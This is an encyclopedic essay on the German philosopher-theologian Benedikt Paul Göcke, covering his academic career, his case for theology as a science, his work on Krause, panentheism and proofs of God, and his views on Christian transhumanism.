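# Benedikt Paul Göcke: career, philosophy of God, and writings on transhumanism and artificial intelligence

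## Education, academic posts and the case for theology as a science

Benedikt Paul Göcke (born 1981) is a German philosopher and theologian who holds the chair for philosophy of religion and philosophy of science at the Catholic-Theological Faculty of Ruhr-Universität Bochum. He writes on the nature of God, on the philosopher Karl Christian Friedrich Krause (1781–1832), and on whether Christians can accept the technological enhancement of human beings.

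### Degrees and posts

Göcke studied philosophy, Catholic theology and religious studies at the University of Münster. He took his first doctorate, in theology, in 2011 with a thesis on Krause under the theologian Klaus Müller. He took his second, in philosophy, in 2013 at the Munich School of Philosophy under Godehard Brüntrup. The philosophy thesis appeared in 2014 as the book *A Theory of the Absolute*.

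By then he had moved to Bochum, where he was a postdoctoral fellow from 2012 to 2015. In 2016 he began to lead an Emmy Noether group there. The German Research Foundation (Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, or DFG) runs the Emmy Noether programme for researchers who do not yet have a permanent professorship. The grant pays for a small team, which the researcher leads independently for several years, and leading it counts as a qualification for a chair. Göcke's group has ended, although some descriptions of him still present it as running. The DFG's project entry *A scientific theology?!* gives its term as 2016 to 2023, and the DFG's personal entry *Professor Dr. Benedikt Göcke* lists it under completed projects.

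Göcke became a junior professor, a fixed-term post in Germany, in 2017. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Einladung zur Antrittsvorlesung von JProf. Dr. Dr. Benedikt Göcke* (2017) announced his inaugural lecture for 5 July on panpsychism, the view that something mind-like exists at the most basic level of reality. In 2018 he won the Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize, which gives ten early-career researchers a year 20,000 euros each, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Award winner Professor Benedikt Göcke*. He became a full professor in 2019.

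Ruhr-Universität Bochum's annotated course catalogue, *Kommentiertes Vorlesungsverzeichnis für das Wintersemester 24/25* (2024), lists Göcke as holder of the "Lehrstuhl für Religionsphilosophie und Wissenschaftstheorie" and Christian Tapp as holder of the separate chair for "Philosophisch-Theologische Grenzfragen" (borderline questions of philosophy and theology). The DFG's database gives the Grenzfragen chair as Göcke's address, probably because the entry dates from the years when the Emmy Noether group was based at that older chair.

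Göcke has also had three affiliations with Oxford, none of them a professorship. He was a junior research fellow in philosophy at Blackfriars, a hall run by the Dominican order, from 2010 to 2013. He has also been a research fellow at the Ian Ramsey Centre for Science and Religion and, since 2017, an associate member of the Faculty of Theology and Religion. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's profile, *Professor Dr. Dr. Benedikt Paul Göcke*, lists the last two as current, but its newest book is from 2018, so the profile is poor evidence that he still has either affiliation.

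### A philosopher among theologians

Catholic theology students in Germany have long had to take some philosophy, usually as a preliminary. When Ruhr-Universität Bochum founded its Catholic faculty in the 1960s, the bishop of Essen, Franz Hengsbach, wanted students to continue philosophy into their later semesters, and he kept his priests' training in Bonn until Bochum set up a chair for this purpose. *Richard Schaeffler wird 90*, the university's birthday tribute to the first holder of that chair, recounts this history and notes that Schaeffler too had worked on theology's standing as a science.

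Much of the teaching at Göcke's chair would fit in an ordinary philosophy department. Its courses in winter 2024/25 included metaphysics, the philosophy of mind and an introduction to philosophy. Its research is closer to theology. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's call for applications, *drei Promotionsstipendien im Bereich der „Science-Engaged Analytic Theology“* (2019), the chair offered three doctoral grants for work on God's action and providence in the world. It asked candidates for proof of knowledge in a natural science and of studies in Catholic theology.

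Analytic theology applies the methods of analytic philosophy to theology, such as explicit definitions and arguments set out in premises. Its defenders think theology can and should be as open to checking as any other discipline. The Emmy Noether group asked whether a theology that belongs to a church can be a science, given that it starts from a creed.

Göcke's employment by a Catholic faculty raises the worry that he could hardly conclude that theology is not a science. Rubin, the university's research magazine, asked him about this in an interview that accompanied its article *Der Streit um Gott* (2018). Göcke replied that in this project he saw himself as a philosopher of science using theology as a case study. He said his hypothesis was that the arguments against theology fail, but that he would report the opposite result if the better arguments supported it. As a student he had come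 across arguments that what he was studying made no sense, and he wanted to examine them more closely.

### What would make theology a science

*A Scientific Theology?* (Göcke 2017) is the fullest short statement of the programme. The journal *TheoLogica* dates the article to 2017, but Göcke's own publication list at Ruhr-Universität Bochum dates it to 2016. It begins with worldviews, which are sets of assumptions through which people understand events in their lives and in the world. A religious worldview includes some claims that are unlikely ever to be verified and that outsiders are not compelled to accept, such as the claim that Jesus Christ is the Son of God. Confessional theology accepts such claims and reflects on them, whereas philosophical theology studies questions about God without a commitment to any creed.

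The word "science" here translates the German *Wissenschaft*, which covers history and philology as well as physics. Göcke assumes that one concept of science applies to all of them, since otherwise every discipline could set its own criteria and there would be no distinction between science and pseudo-science. By his definition, a discipline is a science if it aims at a true theory that answers the questions an ideal scientist would have about some field of experience. Its practitioners must state their methods so that others can follow every step, justify their trust in those methods, and say what would count as evidence for and against the theory.

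Most of the dispute is about what a discipline may assume at the outset, which this does not cover.

### The objections and the replies

Göcke sorts the objections into three families and gives each the same logical form:

1. Scientific theology is possible only if some condition holds.
2. The condition does not hold.
3. So scientific theology is not possible.

He accepts the first premise in each case (with a qualification in the last) and attacks the second.

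The first condition is that theology must have something to study. Critics say it has nothing to study because God does not exist. Some argue that a perfect being would not permit the suffering we see. Others argue that God does not figure in the theories of the natural sciences, and appeal to naturalism, here the view that, apart from abstract objects, we should believe only in things that do.

Göcke argues against the naturalist that natural science does not need the claim that nothing exists beyond nature. That claim is metaphysical, and the Christian worldview includes its denial. This seems right, but it only puts the two sides on an equal footing, and Göcke agrees that the theologian must also give positive reasons for believing in God. He finds this demand a little unfair, though, since nobody asks physicists to prove that the universe exists before they study it.

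His answer on evil is less satisfying. In Rubin he says that theology's idea of God is more complex than that of an all-powerful, morally perfect person, and that a God who creates free human beings has to risk that they will choose evil. That covers what people do to one another but does not obviously cover animal suffering, which Göcke himself lists among the starting points of arguments from evil. The article leaves theologians to work out a theodicy (an explanation of why God allows evil) and concedes that only people who share enough of their assumptions will find it plausible.

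The second condition concerns method. One complaint is that theologians cannot define their central term, and Göcke admits that there may be as many definitions of God as theologians. But physicists have also used "matter", "energy" and "atom" in different senses in different theories. The parallel is only partly useful, because physicists who disagree about what energy fundamentally is can still agree on how to measure it, whereas theologians have no comparable measurement to fall back on.

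A harder complaint is that scientists must be ready to revise any assumption, while no Christian theologian will ever give up the Incarnation, the doctrine that God became man in Jesus. Göcke answers that every science has fixed points. Physicists will not give up the existence of the universe, nor historians the reality of the past. The comparison looks strained, because critics of theology also believe in the universe and the past, and the Incarnation is a far more specific claim about one man in one century. In the magazine interview *A Scientific Theology?!*, Göcke also says that the interpretation of a dogma changes over time, and that religious beliefs can hardly have meant the same thing 2,000 years ago as they do now. So the doctrine does change, in its meaning rather than its wording. A critic could answer that if the meaning can always change, nothing could prove the doctrine wrong.

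The third condition is that theology must not contradict the other sciences. The standard example of a possible conflict is special divine action, in which God brings about particular events, such as miracles. If the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event has a purely physical causal history, such action is ruled out. Göcke replies that naturalists accept causal closure as part of a worldview, much as theists accept God, and that it is neither a finding of physics nor something physicists need to do physics.

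Göcke concedes more to critics on history. Only a minority of historians doubt that Jesus lived, but many biblical narratives, including the two creation stories in Genesis, have turned out to be historically false. When a real scientific result contradicts a theological assumption, theologians have to drop the assumption. They can do this if it is peripheral to the Christian worldview, but Göcke says that scientific Christian theology would be impossible if a central assumption were refuted in this way.

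### Unprovable starting points

Göcke thinks one deeper objection underlies all of this. He quotes a version published in 1974 by the philosopher Edgar Morscher, who argued that theology is not a science because it contains sentences that are not open to criticism by everyone, and a science may not contain such sentences.

Göcke denies the second step. He argues that every science rests on assumptions that nobody can verify and that not everybody has to accept, such as that particles really cause things to happen, or that mathematics is the best language for describing the universe. Physicists discuss the hypothesis that our universe is one of many, and philosophers the thesis that the self is a physical thing, without being excluded from the university. In his view, theologians should also be free to build on their assumptions, so long as these contradict neither each other nor the results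 of other disciplines. He concludes that a scientific and confessional theology is possible and "already at hand".

I would put the crux here: showing that unprovable assumptions do not disqualify a discipline is not yet showing that this discipline qualifies.

The same permission extends to any creed whose theologians state their assumptions explicitly and avoid contradiction, and Göcke accepts this for Islam, among others. A cosmologist can give up an assumption such as the multiverse and remain a cosmologist, whereas a Christian theologian who gives up the Incarnation has, on Göcke's own account, abandoned the core of the subject.

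The group's later work partly addressed this. According to Rubin, it adopted the idea of a research programme from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that we can judge theories only as parts of larger connected systems. Göcke now called "science" a cluster concept, meaning that the sciences share some features but no short list of criteria fits all of them. Lakatos's account suits theology in that it allows scientists to shield a programme's central assumptions from refutation. But he called a programme progressive only while it kept predicting new facts, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a creed.

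At times the project aimed to do more than defend theology. According to the DFG's summary, it would develop a Catholic philosophy of science that can "account for the possibility of science as such", and Göcke claims in *Theologie als Wissenschaft?*, a chapter on five naturalistic objections, that theology has the resources to do this. The idea is that a rational God who wants us to investigate the world would explain why we can. The argument takes up a couple of sentences in the 2017 article, and it will do little to persuade a naturalist because it assumes that God exists.

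The group also produced a three-volume collection, *Die Wissenschaftlichkeit der Theologie*. The first volume (Göcke 2018) gathers historical and systematic perspectives, and the second (Göcke and Ohler 2019) covers the separate Catholic disciplines and their theories of science. The third, on metaphysics, reveals the most about what divides the participants. In their introduction to it, Göcke and Pelz (2019) show how far the question of whether theology needs metaphysics depends on definitions. Theology can do without metaphysics if we know the Christian God only through revelation, grasping revelation takes no doctrine of reason, and metaphysics is the doctrine of reason. It cannot do so if God is defined as being itself and metaphysics as the study of being. The contributors disagree accordingly. Peter Rohs argues for a theology without the supersensible, while Göcke closes the book with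 a note on the impossibility of a scientific theology without metaphysics.

### The quarrel of 2017 and Baab's criticism

In January 2017 Göcke took the case to a wider readership in the Catholic monthly *Herder Korrespondenz*, where he also attacked his colleagues. The article's title declared that reflection on faith is no glass bead game. Göcke wrote that theology's claim to be a science depends on dogmatics, which expounds church doctrine, and fundamental theology, which defends its rational basis. He argued that large parts of both disciplines in the German-speaking world had abandoned philosophical argument for the history and interpretation of texts, and still deferred too much to Kant, who denied that theoretical reason can know anything of God. Theologians who are unwilling to say anything about how the world is, he warned, should not be surprised if they lose their place at the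 university.

Several of them answered. The Freiburg theologian Magnus Striet, a Kantian, wished Göcke luck with a realism that describes the world from God's point of view. Benedikt Kranemann, a liturgy scholar in Erfurt, objected to the ranking of disciplines and pointed out that the others also reflect on their methods. Michael Schüßler, a practical theologian in Tübingen, accused both Göcke and Striet of clinging to fictions of unity.

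The longest of these criticisms comes from the theologian Florian Baab, who also reports the others, in *Echoraum oder Horizont?* (Echo Chamber or Horizon?). Baab had written a dissertation on secular humanism, and Göcke's programme sounded familiar to him because scientifically minded atheists also promise that philosophy, allied with the empirical sciences, will vindicate their worldview. In his view, two such systems can only conflict. He adds that a good analytic philosopher should have defined "worldview". That criticism is fair to the magazine piece, which Baab chose because it was polemical, but the *TheoLogica* article opens with a definition of the term.

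The charge in Baab's title is more damaging. Göcke writes as if philosophy as a whole had returned to the question of God, but only one branch has, the analytic philosophy of religion practised mainly in the English-speaking world. Theologians who engage only with that branch find their own concerns repeated, and most academic philosophers will not notice the conversation. If the aim is to persuade outsiders, this is a serious problem that better arguments alone will not fix.

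Baab also doubts that a theory of God, however well made, can depict God, because it may remain a finite mind's construction. Göcke's two texts of 2017 differ on this point. In the magazine he wants theology to tell us what reality is like, but in the journal he grants that human beings are bound to a perspective and recommends "epistemic humility". In 2018 he endorsed what he called metaphysical realism, the view that things exist, and statements about them are true or false, independently of human consciousness. Baab would prefer a middle way: things exist independently of us, but only conscious beings can apply the notion of truth to statements about them, and nobody can verify a statement alone. A realist may not need to deny any of this.

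Even so, Baab accepts analytic theology as one legitimate voice among many, and he expects its influence to grow because some younger theologians want back the order that their teachers rejected. In his account, Neo-Thomism, the church's once dominant revival of Thomas Aquinas, had given Catholic theology a common language and a taste for precision, and the theologians who broke free of it went in many different directions. When Baab himself studied theology at a large faculty in western Germany between 2004 and 2009, the only text by Aquinas he came across without looking for one was assigned in a philosophy course.

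## The Absolute, panentheism and the argument for God's existence

Baab's doubt whether a finite mind's theory can ever depict God bears directly on the most ambitious part of Göcke's work, his view that philosophers can reason their way to the Absolute, the one unconditioned reality on which everything else depends. Göcke identifies the Absolute with God. He has reasoned to this conclusion in two ways, one drawing on Krause and one on Thomas Aquinas, and it is not obvious that both lead to the same God.

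Krause was a panentheist, who held that the world is in God but that God is more than the world. Pantheists identify God with the world. Classical theists hold that God is simple, unchanging and complete without the world, which God creates freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panentheism*, panentheists differ from classical theists in holding that the world affects God. Reading Religion's review of Göcke's 2018 book on Krause mentions the common complaint that panentheism is far too vague. Much of the vagueness is about what it means for the world to be "in" God.

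### What it means to be in God

Göcke (2013), in *Panentheism and Classical Theism*, tries to define that word precisely. He rules out the spatial sense, then considers other proposals, such as that God energises, experiences or befriends the world, all of which a classical theist could accept. Göcke compares a mother and her child just before and just after birth. Anything important we can say about how close they are is true at both times, although the child is inside her only before birth.

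On Göcke's own definition, x is in y if and only if y's identity completely determines x's identity, while y's identity is not reducible to x's. The sun is in the universe in this sense, since it is the kind of object it is only because the universe is the kind of object it is. Göcke also accepts that the drawer in his desk would not be the same thing if it were not in the desk, since it would have had a different history. That seems too strong, because a woman would also have had a different history if she had skipped breakfast this morning, and few people would conclude that she would have been someone else.

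The definition does not yet separate the two views, because classical theists also think that everything is what it is because of God. Göcke infers that the difference must be modal, meaning that it concerns what is possible and what is necessary. Panentheists hold that there has to be a world, though not necessarily this one, while classical theists hold that there might have been none. The two views therefore differ on whether God needs a world. On panentheism, Göcke writes, "God could not be God if there was no world". On classical theism, the world adds nothing to God, much as butter does not itself change when its price goes up, an example he takes from the philosopher Peter Geach.

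He argues that the other supposed differences disappear. Both sides can say that the world had a beginning or that it has always existed, and both can say that God created it out of nothing, if this means only that God used no prior material.

He also rejects influence as a dividing line. The most plausible way for the world to affect God is through God's knowledge, because God seems to learn something when people act freely. Göcke answers that a sentence like "At noon on Tuesday, Anna freely decides to resign" is timelessly true, and that Anna's decision makes it true. God can know it timelessly without learning it or forcing Anna to do anything. This is a good answer to the worry about freedom, but it only partly answers the question of influence. Göcke grants that if Anna had decided otherwise, God would have known something else. So God does not change over time, but part of what God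 knows still depends on Anna, and many classical theists would not want to say that either.

Göcke concludes in the article that panentheism is not an attractive alternative to classical theism until somebody has a sound argument that there must be a world.

### The quarrel with Lataster

Raphael Lataster, who works on alternatives to classical theism, thought that Göcke had attacked a position he had invented himself. In *The Attractiveness of Panentheism* (2014), he pointed out that Göcke's article never mentions India. In the Purusha Sukta, an ancient Vedic hymn, parts of the world are altered parts of the body of a primordial man or God, and some of God is left over. A world made of God's own substance seems to differ in fact, as well as in necessity, from one that God made out of nothing.

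Lataster also objected that Göcke never explained why a free choice by a necessary God should produce a contingent world (one that might not have existed) under theism but not under panentheism. He added that the conclusion fits badly with the article's last pages, where Göcke doubts that we can conceive of there being nothing at all and sketches arguments for a necessary world.

Göcke answered in *Reply to Raphael Latester* (2014), and the journal *Sophia* later apologised for the misspelt name in the title. Lataster responded that the criticisms still stood, and added that Göcke might have stumbled on a better form of theism while trying to combat panentheism. In *Another Reply to Raphael Lataster* (2015), Göcke argued that Lataster's counterexamples presuppose the distinction they were meant to refute. His reasoning is presumably that, even if the world is God's body, God either could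 or could not exist without it. If God could, the world is contingent and the view counts as classical theism under Göcke's distinction. If God could not, the world is as necessary as God and the view counts as panentheism.

This shows that everyone has to answer the modal question, but not that it is the only question. Two people might agree that God could have existed without a world and still disagree about whether God made it out of nothing or out of God. Lataster has the better argument on this point, and Göcke's modal criterion works better as one test among several than as a definition of panentheism.

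Philosophers have still not settled how to distinguish panentheism from its rivals. Mullins (2016), in *The Difficulty with Demarcating Panentheism*, judged that recent attempts fail and proposed a new one. Lataster and Purushottama Bilimoria suggested a broader concept of panentheism, but Göcke (2019), in *A Reply to Lataster and Bilimoria's "Panentheism(s)"*, called it useless for academic discourse because it refers to positions that contradict one another.

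### Krause's ascent to God

The word "panentheism" comes from Krause. In *On the Importance of Karl Christian Friedrich Krause's Panentheism* (2013), Göcke complains that almost every discussion credits Krause with the term, but his actual view is almost completely unknown. Krause lectured at Jena alongside Hegel from 1802 to 1804 and saw himself as Kant's true successor. He left 256 books and articles. Through Julián Sanz del Río, he gained a following in Spain and Latin America, where his philosophy is called *Krausismo*.

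Krause fared worse in the English-speaking world. Göcke (2018), in *The Panentheism of Karl Christian Friedrich Krause (1781–1832)*, quotes a reference work's description of Krause's coinages as "untranslatable into German, let alone English", and asks how anyone could justify such verdicts when the relevant works had no English translation. Göcke had already published his theology thesis on Krause in German as *Alles in Gott?* (2012). Hanke (2021), reviewing the 2018 book, counts the translation of Krause's technical passages among its particular achievements, although he finds mistakes in the English.

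Krause's system has two parts, an ascent from self-knowledge to God and a descent from God to the world. Göcke (2023), in *Panentheism as cosmopolitanism*, reconstructs the ascent roughly as follows:

1. When I reflect on myself, I find that I am a body, that I am a mind or spirit, and that I am the two united, which is to say a human being.
2. My body belongs to Nature, which surrounds it. My spirit belongs in the same way to a wider realm of Reason, and as a union of the two I belong to humanity.
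3. I did not bring about this union, and neither Nature nor Reason can explain it alone. So I have to ask what grounds all three.
4. Nature, Reason and humanity are each infinite in their own kind. Each is still finite in another respect, because it is not the others. Together they make up the world, which is everything finite.
5. The ground of everything finite cannot itself be finite, or it would need a ground too. It must be infinite and unconditioned, and nothing can lie outside it.

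So far this is only a thought, and someone could have it without its being true. Krause's next step is meant to show that it is true. In his account, knowledge involves a knower, a thing known, and a ground that unites them while leaving both independent. A thought about something beyond me needs a ground beyond me. No finite thing could ground a thought of the infinite, so only the infinite being itself can. When I think of God clearly, then, God is already revealing himself in my thinking. Krause calls this the fundamental intuition of God.

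Krause answers Baab's doubt directly here by denying that we construct the idea of God. Descartes argued similarly that only God could have put the idea of God in him, and the usual reply to Descartes also applies to Krause. A finite mind knows what limits are and can think of something without them. If that is enough to form the idea of an infinite being, the mind can form it without God's help, and having the idea does not prove that God exists. Krause would say that this produces only a word, not the intuition he means, but someone who lacks the intuition has no way to check.

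### From God to the world, and to a league of humanity

In the descent, the philosopher starts from God and derives what is in God. Reason and Nature are two determinations of the one divine being, and humanity is their union. God is also above them, as what Krause calls the "Ur-Essence". Krause rejects pantheism because it identifies the finite with the infinite, which he considers a contradiction. He rejects theism because a world outside God would limit God, who would then not be infinite.

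Krause's argument against theism is weaker than it looks. As Göcke presents it, the theist's world could be understood on its own, without God. But in 2013 Göcke had said that classical theists also believe that everything is what it is because of God. The argument may work against a theist who considers the world self-sufficient, but hardly any classical theist does.

Krause concludes that, since Nature and Reason have equal worth, the spirit is not superior to the body, and we should keep the body healthy and beautiful for its own sake. For him, the history of the world is part of the one life of God, so what happens in the world has consequences for God. He also thinks that since humanity has a single essence in God, human beings ought to realise it freely in time. He sums up all the commandments as "Be human!", or be like God within the limits of your humanity.

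Krause's theory of society concerns how free and independent people can unite so that they live like one rational being. In Göcke's reading, this makes a global league of humanity a postulate of practical reason, a goal we are obliged to work towards. Göcke has co-edited two of Krause's works on these themes, *Das Urbild der Menschheit* and *Das System der Rechtsphilosophie*, and the second includes a plan for a European league of states. He also values Krause as an intercultural thinker, one of the first Europeans to take the Indian roots of European thought seriously in building a system.

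The league may not need the metaphysics. Kant argued for a federation of states in 1795 without supposing that the world is in God, and people who want global institutions today usually appeal to peace or human rights. Panentheism might add a reason to think that humanity is already one thing and that our divisions distort it. That is a stronger claim than most cosmopolitans need, and a liberal may worry about what happens to people who do not want to live as parts of one rational being. Krause answers that the union must be free.

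Göcke also wants to use Krause in current debates about science. In the 2018 book he argues that science presupposes God as the ultimate condition of knowledge, and therefore presupposes theology. This develops the idea from his Emmy Noether project that theology can explain why science is possible. Hanke reports that Krause's metaphysics favours a holistic view of the sciences, on which they cannot all be reduced to one of them, and supplies arguments for panpsychism.

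### Physicalism and panpsychism

The ascent stops at its third step if physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, is true. The mind would then be just another part of Nature, and there would be no union of Nature and Reason to explain. Göcke's separate opposition to physicalism therefore matters to the whole project. He edited the collection *After Physicalism* (2012), and in *A Theory of the Absolute* (2014) he defends the existence of both the soul and the Absolute.

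The two topics are connected because, if conscious subjects are not physical, even a complete physics would not fully describe what reality is ultimately like, which would leave room for a metaphysical account of what grounds both mind and matter. But refuting physicalism does not show that the Absolute exists, because an atheist can believe in souls and hold that mind and matter exist without any further ground.

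Panpsychism is a way of rejecting physicalism without accepting dualism. If something mind-like exists at the most basic level, consciousness does not have to arise from wholly mindless matter. This fits Krause's view that Nature and Reason differ in essence but are each present in the other. Göcke gave his inaugural lecture on panpsychism and then wrote a chapter on it in the Krause book, from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its definition. He later returned to the subject in Brüntrup, Göcke and Jaskolla's collection *Panentheism and Panpsychism* (2020).

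According to the encyclopedia, neither panpsychism nor panentheism entails the other. Panpsychists have a well-known problem explaining how many tiny minds could combine into one like ours. Someone who also accepts panentheism faces the problem again, because they must explain how our minds could be in God's mind and still be ours.

### The proof from intelligibility

Göcke's most recent argument for God, in *Gott existiert* (God Exists; Göcke 2025), a book of about a hundred pages, adapts a proof from Aquinas's early work *De ente et essentia* (On Being and Essence). The book's thesis is that if the world is intelligible, God exists. Göcke does not mention an intuition of the infinite in this argument. He had published an argument in the same tradition in 2022, in a volume he edited with the Bochum theologian Markus Knapp.

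Most of the book is preparatory. Göcke argues that Christian faith has content only if it includes claims about reality that could be true or false, and that believers must support these claims with sound arguments. He defines God as the transcendent origin of reality. Given his metaphysical realism, this origin cannot be a useful fiction, a construct of our minds or, as in Kant, a postulate of practical reason.

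The proof itself moves from the intelligibility of reality to its contingency, then to its origin, and then to God. In outline, and with Aquinas's reasoning filled in, it runs like this:

1. Reality is intelligible. Things do not exist for no reason, and we can in principle understand why they exist.
2. The things around us are contingent. What a thing is does not settle whether it is. Aquinas's example is that I can understand what a phoenix is without knowing whether there are any.
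3. A contingent thing therefore gets its existence from something else, because it would already have to exist in order to give existence to itself.
4. A series of things that all receive their existence cannot explain why there is any existence to receive, even if the series is endless.
5. So there is something that does not receive existence from anything else, and it is the origin of everything that does.
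6. We can call this origin "God".

Critics have traditionally attacked the fourth step. Hume suggested that once we have explained each member of a series by the one before, nothing remains to explain. Aquinas's defenders answer that he means a series in which every member depends on the others here and now, not a series in time, like parents and children. For example, carriages without an engine will not move, however many we add. The example is persuasive for motion, but it is much less clear that things pass existence along in this way. The phoenix example does not settle the question, because it shows only that I can know one fact without knowing another.

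Most atheists would reject the first step, though. They can agree that we should look for explanations and still think that explanation ends somewhere, perhaps with the universe itself. Göcke thinks nobody would seriously want to accept this view. But Bertrand Russell readily accepted it in a 1948 radio debate, when he said that the universe is just there and that is all, and science went on as before. The proof requires that everything contingent have an explanation, but physicists need only assume that many things do.

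Simon Schäfer praised the book's conceptual clarity in the newspaper *Die Tagespost*, but another reviewer, a Catholic philosopher, thought that Göcke claimed far too much for analytic philosophy. This reviewer argued that philosophers disagree about first principles for good reasons, so the strength of any proof depends on premises that other competent people may reject. This is a fair warning about the word "proof", but it does not identify a false premise. The reviewer also objected to the book's ending, where Göcke says that Christian theologians can reject the proof only if they deprive the doctrine of creation out of nothing of its philosophical basis. The reviewer replied that Christians hold that doctrine because of revelation, so they could keep it and still think that the proof fails.

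Göcke himself once described a problem with the last step. In *An Analytic Theologian's Stance on the Existence of God*, Göcke (2013) goes through Aquinas's Five Ways and finds that each reaches an unmoved mover, an uncaused cause or something similar, and that Aquinas then adds that everyone calls this God. Göcke names this addition the "act of baptism" and says it is logically arbitrary. In philosophy, "God" is only a placeholder for whatever the ultimate ground turns out to be, and theologians must also show that their God fits the description. By that standard, the 2025 proof, if it works, shows that reality has an origin, but not that this origin is good, cares about anyone or became man.

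### Is it still the God of panentheism?

The premise about the contingency of reality and the closing chapter on creation out of nothing both sound like classical theism. But the chapter does little to settle whether the position is classical theism or panentheism, because Göcke had already argued in *Panentheism and Classical Theism* that panentheists can accept creation out of nothing too. His own criterion for distinguishing the two is whether there had to be a world.

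The same article contains an argument that poses a problem for Göcke's later proof of 2025, which relies on both the principle of sufficient reason and the contingency of things. If the world is contingent and everything has a sufficient reason, then the reason for there being a world is either contingent or necessary. A contingent reason needs a further reason, and so on without end. If the reason is necessary and sufficient, the world could not have failed to exist, so it is not contingent. Göcke concluded that classical theists must reject or weaken the principle of sufficient reason, while panentheists can accept it as it stands.

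Göcke could weaken the principle, so that every contingent thing has a cause but the cause does not make it inevitable. God could then have created nothing, and the proof leads to classical theism. Or he could weaken "contingent" to mean only that a thing does not exist by its own nature. God may then still have to produce a world, and panentheism survives. The proof works with either change, and Göcke's texts leave the choice open.

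Krause would probably have objected to the whole procedure. He wrote in 1813 that we cannot prove the intuition of the infinite substance from the principle of sufficient reason and can only show that it is present in the human mind. In his ascent, the principle prompts the question about God, but God's presence in our thinking answers it.

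## Moderate transhumanism and the immortal Christian cyborg

Krause told people to be like God within the limits of their humanity. Since 2017 Göcke has been asking whether those limits have to remain the ones set by biology. He is more favourable to transhumanism, the programme of using technology to improve human nature beyond its present biological limits, than several theologians whose work he has edited.

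### How he came to the subject

Göcke does not appear to have explained what drew him to transhumanism, so his path to it can only be inferred from dates and footnotes. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's publication list, he translated two essays in 2005 for a German collection on the value of human nature. In one, the American bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt asked whether human nature can guide human action. In the other, the Israeli philosopher David Heyd asked whether "human nature" is an oxymoron. In 2014 Göcke published an essay on exotheology, which considers what extraterrestrial life would mean for religious belief. Aliens and cyborgs both raise the question of how much of Christianity depends on belonging to one biological species, but that may not be why he moved from one topic to the other.

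The evidence is better for the translations. Sixteen years later, Göcke and Anna Sindermann, who had also worked with him on the problem of evil, wrote *Flieg, Aua, Flieg!?* (roughly, "Fly, Ouch, Fly!?") for Greschat and Jahnel's collection *Dem Schmerz begegnen* (2021). The paper cites both essays where its argument most depends on them. Engelhardt holds that, in secular morality, human biology sets no limit on how far we may redesign it. Heyd holds that "human nature" means either the traits typical of the species, which don't settle what we should do, or an ideal of what people should be, which already contains the values we hoped to derive from it.

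Göcke's main article on the subject, *Christian Cyborgs*, came out in *Faith and Philosophy* (2017). In April of that year, his junior professorship and a Catholic academy held a conference in Münster with scholars from six countries. The conference led to *Designobjekt Mensch*, a collection of essays on the human being as an object of design, which Göcke and Meier-Hamidi (2018) introduce.

### Transhumanism and posthumanism

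As described in that introduction, transhumanists believe that human beings can and should develop themselves further by technical means. They favour genetic, neurotechnological and prosthetic interventions, which may improve a bodily function or remove a limit altogether. This development could end in a fusion of human and machine, or in a being that exists only in cyberspace.

Göcke's own chapter in the book divides this programme in two. Moderate transhumanists accept only quantitative improvements, which give people more of a property they already have. Radical transhumanists also call for qualitative changes that take people beyond the biological limits of their nature. A better memory would therefore be a moderate change, and a new sense for magnetic fields a radical one. The boundary is less clear for lifespan. Living to 150 would be a quantitative change, but a life with no natural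 end could be either more of the same or a new kind of existence.

In 2021 Göcke and Sindermann draw a different distinction, between transhumanism and technological posthumanism. Transhumanists usually want to improve the human organism, for instance with implants, while posthumanists want to leave biological existence behind, for example by living as a digital copy. The posthumanists' hope depends on the theory that consciousness is identical with the functional structure of the brain, or on a similar theory.

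Göcke's opposition to physicalism gives him a reason, independent of his faith, to doubt this. In *Designobjekt Mensch*, Ralph Stefan Weir argues in detail that most plans for uploading a mind presuppose naturalism, and that there is currently no good reason to think the person would survive the procedure.

### What Christians may accept

*Christian Cyborgs* argues that Christians can in principle endorse the whole transhumanist agenda of changing human nature to suit our needs, because nothing in Christian faith contradicts it. It also argues that, given certain moral assumptions, Christians should endorse a moderate enhancement of human nature.

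Given this permission, critics have to show that enhancement conflicts with a specific doctrine. The obvious candidate is creation. If God made human beings as they are, perhaps they should stay that way.

Göcke and Sindermann's chapter contains an argument that bears on this. They present it as the reasoning of trans- and posthumanists, although they defend its steps in their own voice:

1. *Homo sapiens* is a contingent result of evolution. If we ran the history of life again, our species might not appear.
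2. A contingent result of evolution has no normative status. Something has a normative status only if it has the properties it ought to have because someone intentionally gave it them. A corkscrew has one, and a heap of leaves that the wind has blown together does not.
3. If our species has no normative status, we have no duty to preserve it in its present form or to make sure that it continues.
4. Whatever we have no duty to preserve, we may change.
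5. So we may reshape our species, or even replace it, as long as we violate no basic moral principle in doing so.

The popular German philosopher Richard David Precht has dismissed the trans- and posthumanist view of evolution as scientific humbug, on the grounds that it treats evolution as an agent with plans. Göcke and Sindermann call this a straw man, and they are right about the transhumanist argument at issue here, which depends on evolution having no plans.

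The second step is much harder for a Christian to accept. Göcke and Sindermann acknowledge that the argument would fail if God had intended human beings to be exactly as they are. They consider a model on which God steers genetic mutations through quantum events, judge its metaphysical and scientific difficulties too great, and set the option aside, "at least" from the standpoint of trans- and posthumanists. But most Christians believe that God wanted there to be human beings, even if they have no theory of how he brought this about. A few years earlier, Göcke had argued against naturalists that God could act in the world. So this argument alone cannot justify the permission for Christians.

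The best support for the claim in *Christian Cyborgs* comes from another chapter of *Designobjekt Mensch*, by the theologian Johannes Grössl. He lists three features that Christian theology treats as essential to human persons: they are moral subjects, they are made for relationships with others, and they can think of God and accept his revelation in faith. Grössl would accept transhumanism only if it leaves all three intact. On this view, God wanted persons of a certain kind and cares little which genes or organs they have. Someone with an artificial heart and a brain implant can still pray and keep promises. This reply is Grössl's, not Göcke's, but it fits the claim better than the argument from evolution does.

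A critic might also argue that Christians cannot give up the body. According to *Enhancing the Imago Dei*, Christian anthropology treats embodiment, including its vulnerability and finitude, as essential to human nature, which is why Christians believe in the resurrection of the body. The article accepts moderate enhancement and contrasts this view of the body with the hope of uploading minds. *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* argues that if we are human animals, we cannot become inorganic, because no animal can. A procedure that replaced every organic part would therefore end our existence and put something else in our place. Even if each of us is a person distinct from the human animal, the procedure would kill the animal.

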